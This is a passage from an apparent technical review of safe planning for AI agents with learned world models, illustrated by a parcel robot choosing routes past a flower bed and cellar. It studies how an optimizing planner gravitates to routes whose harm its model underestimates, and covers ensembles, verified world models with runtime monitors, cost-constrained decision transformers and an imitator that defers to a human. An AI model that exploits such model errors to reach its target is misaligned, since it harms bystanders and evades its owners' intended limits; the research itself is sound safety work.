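The round-trip check proposed by Tian and colleagues uses a second, small network to estimate how much the agent must have moved between two successive predicted situations. The planner then penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that movement. The check adds at most about 3 per cent to the planning time. But it brought no significant gain for the six planners that rarely lost a solution, and for one of them success was 52 per cent with the check and 67 per cent without it. Limiting the actions also lowered success on two other tasks.

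The developers' own procedure for Wall avoids most of the trouble. It stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. The agent solved 88 per cent of the problems within two plans. Replanning works well for mistakes that the agent can undo, but not for those it can't, such as a robot wrecking the cellar.

### Penalizing uncertainty

The usual remedy is to make uncertain options less attractive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form for an agent that maximizes reward,

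adjusted reward = reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A planner with a safety criterion would add the uncertainty to its penalty instead. To estimate uncertainty, designers often train an *ensemble*, which is several models that learn from the same data with different random starting points, and measure how much their predictions disagree.

Suppose the parcel robot has five models. They agree about the paved path and the flower bed, but four predict an impact of 0 for the cellar and one predicts 5. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

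| Penalty for the cellar | Runs through the cellar, with β = 3 |
|---|---|
| Average prediction (1) | 8% |
| Average plus standard deviation (3) | 1 in 5,000 |
| Worst prediction (5) | 1 in 2 million |
| Any of these, if all five models predict 0 | 63% |

The last row shows the weakness of ensembles. None of the five models has seen a cellar run, so they won't necessarily disagree about it. Something similar probably happened on Wall, where the ensemble helped only moderately. The positions stored in the training data were wrong, and models that learn from the same wrong positions are likely to make the same mistake. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* also notes that badly estimated uncertainty often degrades performance by itself.

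Worst-case methods take the idea furthest. They evaluate each policy under every model that fits the log and choose the policy whose worst result is best. This rules out the cellar if any of those models predicts serious damage there. It also rules out useful options that nobody has tried.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) show this drawback with two slot-machine arms. The log contains only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. The ensemble's uncertainty about the second arm is about ten times as large, so with a strong enough penalty the agent never tries it, however well it pays. Their alternative drops the penalty, treats the models in the ensemble as possible worlds, and trains an agent to use what it observes to do well on average across them. That agent tries the second arm briefly,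 earning slightly less than the penalized agent if the second arm is worse and clearly more if it is better.

On 33 standard datasets, this method did about as well overall as leading cautious ones and set new records on seven, though these results measure only reward. One pull of a bad arm does almost no harm, but one exploratory trip through the cellar does 10 damage. Dima and colleagues mention a similar option for planners with imperfect models: favouring actions likely to yield information. This criterion would lead the parcel robot to favour the cellar because the log contains no data about it.

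Ni and colleagues also found that long predictions can be useful despite the *H*² in the error bound. Their agent trained on imagined episodes that often ran for 64 to 512 steps, and stopped each one when the ensemble's disagreement became too large. Shorter episodes worked worse because the agent had to rely on a learned estimate of later rewards, which tended to be too high. The bound describes the worst case, and a model can do much better where it has good data, provided the designers can tell where it doesn't.

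### Correcting the model on its own

A defender of aspiration-based planning can reply that none of this counts against the decision rule. The informal introduction to *Aspiration-Based Designs* accepts that no real agent will have a perfect world model, but proposes assuming a fixed and sufficiently good one for now, so that researchers can get the decision rule right before they deal with learning. People can then inspect and repair the model separately. If the robot's owners learn what is in the cellar, they can correct one prediction without changing the rest of the system.

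Results on the Wall task support this reply. Tian and colleagues traced the failures to an error in the stored positions, which recorded only half of each movement visible in the images. After they corrected the positions and retrained the model, the unchanged planner's success rate rose from 39 to 82 per cent.

The case also shows how hard it can be to find the error. The faulty model looked normal by the usual measure, which is prediction error on data kept back from training. The researchers found the problem by running the plans and seeing them fail. To find an underestimated harm this way, owners would have to let the robot cause it or use a simulator, which is itself a world model and may leave out the same harm.

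One correction is not enough, because once the owners have fixed the prediction for the cellar, the planner will favour whichever remaining route has the most underestimated penalty. The owners need to keep using the planner to find errors until the plans it selects turn out as predicted. This is practical for a robot with a few dozen routes but much harder for a large network that predicts millions of situations. Some criteria also require more from the network than others. As Dima and colleagues note, criteria based on entropy, such as disordering potential, need the transition probabilities themselves, which many learning methods never estimate.

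### Safety guarantees from verified world models

Some researchers want to replace this cycle of testing and repair with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check. Dima and colleagues present their planner as a possible contribution to this programme because it can guarantee limits on the probabilities of listed events.

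The guarantee holds only relative to the world model. A verifier could correctly prove that a robot never causes damage in a model where the cellar is harmless, even if the real cellar is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to predict too many effects rather than too few. In such a model, an unexplored cellar could contain anything.

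Such caution can make tasks impossible. Suppose the designers can't exclude an unknown danger with a 0.001 chance of causing an accident at each step, so they add it to the model. Over 100 steps, the predicted chance of an accident is then at least 9.5 per cent. A planner with a limit of 5 per cent has to refuse the task, though it could accept tasks of up to 51 steps. For the planner to accept the 100-step task, the designers would need better evidence about the danger or a higher limit.

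The successes of formal verification so far are in software. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan for a British research programme, cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Along with other verified components, seL4 withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because engineers can write down exactly what a program's instructions do. The helicopter's proofs covered its code, so they didn't need a model of the weather.

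Progress on world models for physical systems has been slower. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal and says they "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model and a simplified, checkable version of it at the same time. It cites early results, such as learned models with measurable simplification error, but presents the overall approach as a vision.

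The British programme has moved away from physical systems for now. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, backs it with £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could control things like energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA has since redirected £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof, and its *Safeguarded AI* page says it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical applications. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Ammann says the plan changed because AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on verified "gatekeepers" for AI became less likely. Physical systems remain a later aim, and some earlier projects continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

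Nobody appears to have verified a world model of anything as open as a household garden. Ammann also expects that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to check. The programme plans to add monitors that raise an alarm when what happens differs from what the model predicted. For the parcel robot, such a monitor would detect the model's mistake about the cellar the first time the robot wrecked the cellar.

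## Using criteria only among behaviours the data support

The planner's world model was wrong about the cellar because nobody had ever sent a robot through it. Designers can see this gap in the log, which contains no cellar runs, so they can use the data to limit what the robot may do and explicit criteria to choose within that limit. A planner can penalise any departure from recorded behaviour, a return-conditioned model can take a limit on harm as an extra input, and an imitator can refuse to act when it is unsure what people would do.

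### A penalty for leaving the default policy

To use the KL divergence from a default policy π₀ as a criterion, as Dima and colleagues propose, the planner has to score one action at a time, and today's action affects how unusual its later actions will have to be. The penalty is therefore recursive. Write *D*(*s*) for the divergence the planner expects to build up from situation *s* to the end of the episode, where *D* is zero. Then

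penalty(*s*, *a*) = ln( *p̂* / π₀(*a* | *s*) ) + E[ *D*(*s*′) ],

*D*(*s*) = Σ π(*a* | *s*) ( ln( π(*a* | *s*) / π₀(*a* | *s*) ) + E[ *D*(*s*′) ] ),

where E averages over the situations *s*′ that may follow. The number *p̂* is a guess at how likely the planner is to take the action, because it can't know this before it has scored the candidates. Dima and colleagues suggest 1/(*d* + 2) for *d* measures, which is ⅓ when there is only one.

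With the log as the default policy, the penalty is ln(0.333/0.3), or 0.1 nats, for the paved path, 1.2 nats for the flower bed, and infinite for the cellar. The recursive term matters in longer tasks. Suppose a lane is blocked half the time, and the only way to stay on target at the blockage is an action people took in 1 of 100 cases. The recursion then adds ½ × ln(100), or 2.3 nats, to the penalty for entering the lane. If the planner's world model includes the blockage, this gives it a reason to avoid the lane even before it observes whether the lane is blocked.

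In a softmin choice, this penalty turns into a multiplication by the data share. If the total penalty is three times the predicted impact plus the departure from the log, and β is 1, each route's weight is proportional to

data share × exp(−3 × predicted impact).

The guess *p̂* is the same for every route, so it cancels. For the three routes that always return 10, with the faulty prediction for the cellar, this gives the following result.

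| Route | Share of the log | Predicted impact | Weight | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, paved path | 30% | 0.2 | 0.165 | 97% |
| B, flower bed | 10% | 1.0 | 0.005 | 3% |
| D, cellar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot crosses the flower bed on 3 per cent of its runs, compared with 25 per cent when only the log determines its route. It never enters the cellar, whereas without the data share the same planner chose the cellar on 63 per cent of runs.

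### Return-conditioned models with a cost limit

A return-conditioned model can apply a criterion that limits harm without a world model if the log records that harm. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model two numbers at each step, the return still to collect and the harm still allowed. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the first number and the harm incurred from the second.

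The requested return and the cost limit can conflict. If no recorded episode achieves both, the model may reach the return by breaking the limit. Liu and colleagues resolve this by taking the highest-return recorded episode that respects the limit, labelling it with the impossible request, and adding it to the training data. The model then learns to give up return rather than exceed the cost limit. They also make the policy stochastic, because a deterministic one is more prone to systematic errors that take it outside the data.

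The model was tested on five simulated tasks in which cars, drones and four-legged robots run between two boundaries or drive in circles inside a safe region. Leaving the permitted area counts as a violation, and so does speeding in the running tasks. The limit was 10 violations per episode.

| Model | Average return (100 = best recorded) | Average cost (1 = the limit) | Tasks over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
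| Decision Transformer with a cost input added | 86.4 | 4.42 | 5 of 5 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | none |
| The same without relabelled episodes | 85.0 | 1.54 | 5 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe episodes only | 71.0 | 0.39 | none |

Adding a cost input was therefore not enough. With the relabelled episodes, the achieved return rose with the requested return and then levelled off, while the cost stayed within the limit, as an owner with a target return would want. But few real logs are as favourable as these data, which Liu and colleagues collected from an agent trained under gradually looser limits and then thinned to cover the range of costs and returns evenly.

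The same model did worse on a larger benchmark, where Bai and colleagues ran it on 34 tasks, including simulated driving, with three cost limits for each. Its average cost exceeded the limit on 11 tasks, compared with five for their own version, with its reweighted episodes and cost penalty. On the driving tasks, their version raised the average return from 0.40 to 0.69 of the recorded range and lowered the cost from 0.95 to 0.71 of the limit. Plain imitation of safe episodes exceeded the limit on six tasks, so the main advantage of their version over imitation was higher return.

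Meeting several limits at once is harder still. Ni, You and colleagues (2026), in *CORMA*, tested ten tasks with two or three limits each: one on collisions or boundaries, one on high speed and, in most tasks, one on low speed. An adapted Constrained Decision Transformer broke at least one limit, on average, in nine of the ten tasks, while CORMA broke none. CORMA trains a separate small network for each limit to estimate a realistic return within that limit, combines the estimates, and passes the result to the network that picks actions. When a single network estimated the return for all the limits together, the model broke limits in all ten tasks. In a drone task, CORMA also stayed within combinations of limits absent from its training data. However, it sets its own target return, so an owner who needs a return of exactly 10 would have to give up that part of the design.

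All these costs are averages over episodes, so a model with an average of 0.95 can still exceed the limit in many episodes. An average over tasks can also be below the limit when the costs on some tasks are above it. On one group of 17 tasks, Bai and colleagues' model averaged 0.95 but exceeded the limit on four.

These methods also depend on labels. The simulators record every violation automatically, but somebody would have to go through the parcel robot's log and mark each trampled flower. *OSIL* (2026) is designed to reduce this work by inferring what is unsafe from a set of non-preferred episodes, without a label for each step. With either kind of label, the owners can't limit how often the robot frightens hedgehogs unless somebody has noticed it happening.

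### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

The weights in the robot's table also minimize the sum of three times the average predicted impact and the KL divergence from the log. If a learned network replaces the log, the result is an optimizer penalized for diverging from an imitator. That arrangement failed in the silent-teacher experiment because a learned imitator gives some probability to things people would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to a different imitator, the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

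Like the idealized Bayesian imitator described earlier, this imitator keeps a large set of weighted models of the demonstrator, but it chooses an action differently, in three steps.

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
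3. These probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator keeps three models of a human courier.

| | Paved path | Flower bed | Cellar | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 75% | 25% | 0 | |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% | 0 | |
| Model 3 | 70% | 20% | 10% | |
| Cautious imitator | 70% | 20% | 0 | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three models and sometimes go through the cellar. The cautious one doesn't, because one plausible model is enough to rule out the cellar.

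The central guarantee is that the imitator will probably always keep the true model of the demonstrator. If that model's starting weight is *w*, the probability of this is at least 1 − α/*w*, which is 99 per cent when *w* is one in 1,000 and α is one in 100,000. As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action on its own initiative that the demonstrator would never take.

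According to Cohen and colleagues, this solves the problem with KL limits. A policy within, say, 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the real demonstrator. The cautious imitator gives the cellar zero probability, so no finite budget lets an optimizer go there. With the imperfect network, 4.6 nats were enough. The drawback is that disagreement among the kept models uses up the budget even when the agent does nothing odd. If they agree on only 90 per cent of the probability, every decision uses at least ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats, so 100 such decisions use at least 10. Sometimes no policy fits the budget, and the agent must then be free to stop or ask.

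Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. The expected sum of the cubes of its asking probabilities, over all time, is at most

*m* α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12),

where *m* is the number of actions. This is finite, but with three actions and the values above it comes to about 7 × 10¹⁹, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step for longer than anyone could use it. A further theorem limits the probability of bad events over a whole run, including the steps where the demonstrator chose. With the same values and 100 steps, this limit drops below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−90,000,000). The theorem is useful for things the demonstrator would never do and has no practical force for things that are merely rare.

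The imitator did much better in a small test than the theorem requires. It stood in for a travel agent who chooses four features of a restaurant, such as vegetarian options, for three fussy clients. It had about half a million models of her, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps, clients made about 12,300 requests, and the imitator asked the agent about 487 times on average, or on about 4 per cent of requests. A client would quit if there was strong evidence that the choices weren't being made as the agent would make them, but no client quit in 20 runs.

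The method isn't practical yet. The general version needs a set of models far too large to compute with, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it on a language model. The theorems assume that one of the models describes the demonstrator exactly, which is unrealistic for a human courier. Designers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight without knowing that weight. Finally, somebody has to be available to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) notes that a capable mentor can be expensive or impractical at scale, and studies agents that abstain instead. The abstaining method learns efficiently only when a few numbers describe each situation, and Plaut proves that safe exploration is impossible if every situation is far from anything familiar.

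Cruder versions run on real systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot requests help when several learned policies disagree or when it estimates that it will probably fail. How well this works depends on how accurate both estimates are. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a method that draws an output from one of several models chosen at random. To get the probability of accepting that output, the method averages the few lowest probabilities the models assign to it and divides by the average across all the models. It abstains after too many rejections. With five models and the three lowest probabilities, it never accepts a cellar run to which only one or two models give a probability above zero. If all five make the same mistake, it accepts the cellar as readily as the paved path. Cohen and colleagues have the same reservation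 about replacing their full set of models with an ensemble. Where a catastrophe is possible, they would want a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

### How good the data and the model have to be

The robot example shows what happens when one of the two sources is wrong. The impact model might wrongly predict 0 for the cellar instead of 10, or a network trained on the log might wrongly give the cellar 1 per cent of the runs that return 10. The average damage per run is calculated with β = 3 for the planner and the same strength of impact penalty in the combination.

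| What is wrong | Data alone | Planner alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Impact model | 0.25 | 6.3 | 0.03 |
| Data model | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.35 | 6.3 | 0.26 |

The combined robot stays out of the cellar if either source is right. When both are wrong, it goes there on 2.3 per cent of its runs, more than twice the share the data model assigned to the cellar, because the cellar ranks as the cleanest route under the criterion.

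This amplification can make the combination worse than the data alone. If the network gives the cellar 1 per cent of all runs, as in the earlier example, the cellar accounts for 2.5 per cent of successful runs. The combined robot then takes the cellar on 5.6 per cent of its runs and causes average damage of 0.59, compared with 0.49 for data-based selection. The combination does more damage than the data alone when the error exceeds about 1.7 per cent of successful runs. A stronger impact penalty sends the robot to the cellar more often. With the smaller error and a penalty of ten times the impact instead of three, it goes there on 9 per cent of its runs.

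The two mistakes in the bottom row of the table are also more likely to occur together than independent mistakes would be. Because the training data contain no cellar runs, the impact model is wrong about the cellar and the network can't rule out that the couriers would go there.

Designers can give the data more weight by doubling the penalty for departing from the log. Each route's data share is then squared, and the smaller error puts the robot in the cellar on only 0.03 per cent of its runs. But this also makes the robot more likely to repeat bad behaviour that is common in the log. If a log has 100 runs on the path and 300 across the flower bed, and there are no errors anywhere, the planner alone crosses the bed on 8 per cent of its runs, the combination on 21 per cent, and the combination with the doubled penalty on 45 per cent. A blunter alternative is to remove every route with less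 than 2 per cent of the successful runs. This excludes the cellar at the smaller error, but it also excludes any safe behaviour that is rare.

Combining the rules requires some safe successes in the log and an impact model that is accurate about recorded behaviour, but this is less than either rule needs from its own source alone. The safe successes needn't be the majority if the criteria can identify them, and the impact model needs to be accurate only about recorded behaviour, where it has examples to learn from. If the robot knows exactly which routes people took, errors in the impact model can't raise the average damage above 1, the damage done by the worst recorded way of returning 10. With the planner alone, they could raise it to the cellar's 10.

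The weak point is the assumption of exact knowledge. It is reasonable for six routes, which are easy to count, but in a large task a network has to estimate whether an action resembles what people did. The protection depends entirely on the accuracy of those estimates in the situations with the least data.

### When no recorded behaviour reaches the target

If the owners ask for a return of 30, every recorded route has a weight of zero. A planner without the data limit might find an unrecorded route that returns 30, but the combined robot has to refuse, settle for less, or ask a person. It would also ignore a new ramp that returned 10 and harmed nothing, until somebody had used it and the run was logged.

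A world model recovers part of this loss because it can join familiar steps in a new order. In the earlier 20-step task, a high-return episode would appear in the log only about once in ten billion episodes, but a planner could assemble one from separately recorded steps. Each right choice counts for ln(10), or 2.3 nats, so the ten it needs come to 23 nats. However, the data then contain no example of the whole sequence, and the bound on unlisted harms, which applies to whole episodes, allows those harms to grow by a factor of ten billion. Steps that are safe individually may be harmful together, as when three crossings in a row kill the flowers.

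Cost-conditioned models have trouble combining parts of different recorded episodes. Wang and Zhou (2025) observe in *Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-Based Constraints* that the Constrained Decision Transformer often can't produce policies better than those in its data. To help it do so, they relabel the episodes with learned value estimates. But a model that exceeds the recorded returns can also exceed the cost limit. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the Decision Transformer with a simple cost input achieved a slightly higher return than the best recorded episode, at almost 12 times the permitted cost.

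Cohen and colleagues expect their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level without catastrophe, but not the best performance possible. The parcel robot's owners can extend the limit by having a person carefully try a new route and adding the run to the log. This works for a ramp, but if no person can reach the target safely, the owners have to lower the target or rely on the world model alone.
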